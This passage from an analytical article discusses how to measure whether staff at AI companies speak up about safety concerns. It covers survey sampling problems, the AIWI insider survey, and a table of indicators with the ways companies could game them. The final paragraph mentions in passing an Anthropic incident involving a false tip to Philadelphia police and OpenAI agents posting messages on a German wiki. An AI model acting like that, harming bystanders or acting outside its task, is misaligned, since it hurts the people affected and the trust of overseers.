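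The question behind this figure covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count. Someone who had raised 50 concerns and held back one would also count. But the question left out people who stayed silent because they thought speaking up was pointless, which earlier research found to be a more common reason than fear.

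Sampling is a bigger problem. Pollsters have no public list of AI workers from which to draw a random sample, and the term can cover anyone from a researcher at a frontier developer to a programmer who adds a chatbot to a shopping site. People with a grievance may also be more willing to answer. A marketing agency benefits from a dramatic headline, which doesn't make the result false but is a reason to want a second survey. The 82% suggests that silence is common among the people who answered, but it isn't a sound estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic.

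A survey by AIWI and Coventry University has a better-defined population because it is open only to employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It covers whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. To keep out impostors, AIWI includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer and looks for contradictory responses. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to rank the companies.

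This design also has limits. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and staff who follow a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. AIWI promises not to collect metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to detect fakes, a contradiction that might deter cautious engineers from taking part.

Companies could solve most of these problems by sending the same survey to all their staff and letting a university collect the answers. Researchers would then know how many people received it and what share replied. A low response rate, such as 20% of a safety team, would also be informative.

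### Indicators that are hard to fake

An AI company can improve its survey scores by running the survey at a favourable time. Records of what happened after someone raised a concern are harder to fake, although a determined manager can distort any measure. The indicators below would work best if an outside auditor could check a sample of the cases.

| Indicator | How a company could game it | How an auditor could notice |
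|---|---|---|
| Share of safety concerns that get a full answer within ten days | Send quick but empty replies, or relabel concerns as questions | Ask the people who raised them whether the reply dealt with the problem |
| Share of launches that a concern delayed, restricted or stopped | Add spare days to the schedule and call them a delay, or make trivial changes | Compare the release file before and after the concern |
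| Share of deliberately planted faults that staff report | Plant easy faults, or warn the team | Choose the faults and the date |
| Pay and promotion of people who raised concerns, two years later | Leave out those who resigned | Start from the list of reports, not the list of current staff |
| Share of serious incidents that the company found before outsiders did | Classify embarrassing incidents as minor | Reclassify a sample without knowing who found each one |

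The first indicator depends heavily on how it is defined. Suppose staff raise 60 concerns in a year, and the company answers 40 of them, typically within three days, but leaves 20 open for months. It could truthfully report a median answer time of three days by counting only the answered concerns. Of all 60, no more than 67% got an answer within ten days. The company should also report how long the oldest concern has been open, since that may be the one nobody wants to deal with.

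The number of launches changed because staff raised concerns has no ideal value. If a company makes 40 releases in a year and concerns change none of them, either it prepares releases very well or objections have no effect. If concerns change 30, staff are evidently speaking up, but the company is probably proposing releases before they are ready. An auditor would learn more than the count shows by reading about three launches that were changed and three that went ahead despite an objection.

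Tracking what happens to the careers of people who raise concerns would give staff the evidence they most need before deciding whether to speak up. But the numbers will be small, and in a small company a published figure could identify someone. Several companies could give their records to one trusted body, which would publish only the combined result. This would protect individuals, but it would also hide which company treats people who raise concerns worst.

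The fifth indicator would have favoured Anthropic in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the company discovered the incident itself, although it was slow to find and report it. The indicator would also have missed OpenAI's silence about its agents' messages on the German wiki, because OpenAI knew about them before outside researchers published the story. Adding the time between discovery and disclosure would fix that. A company should publish the definitions of its measures before the year begins, so that it can't adjust them after seeing the results.
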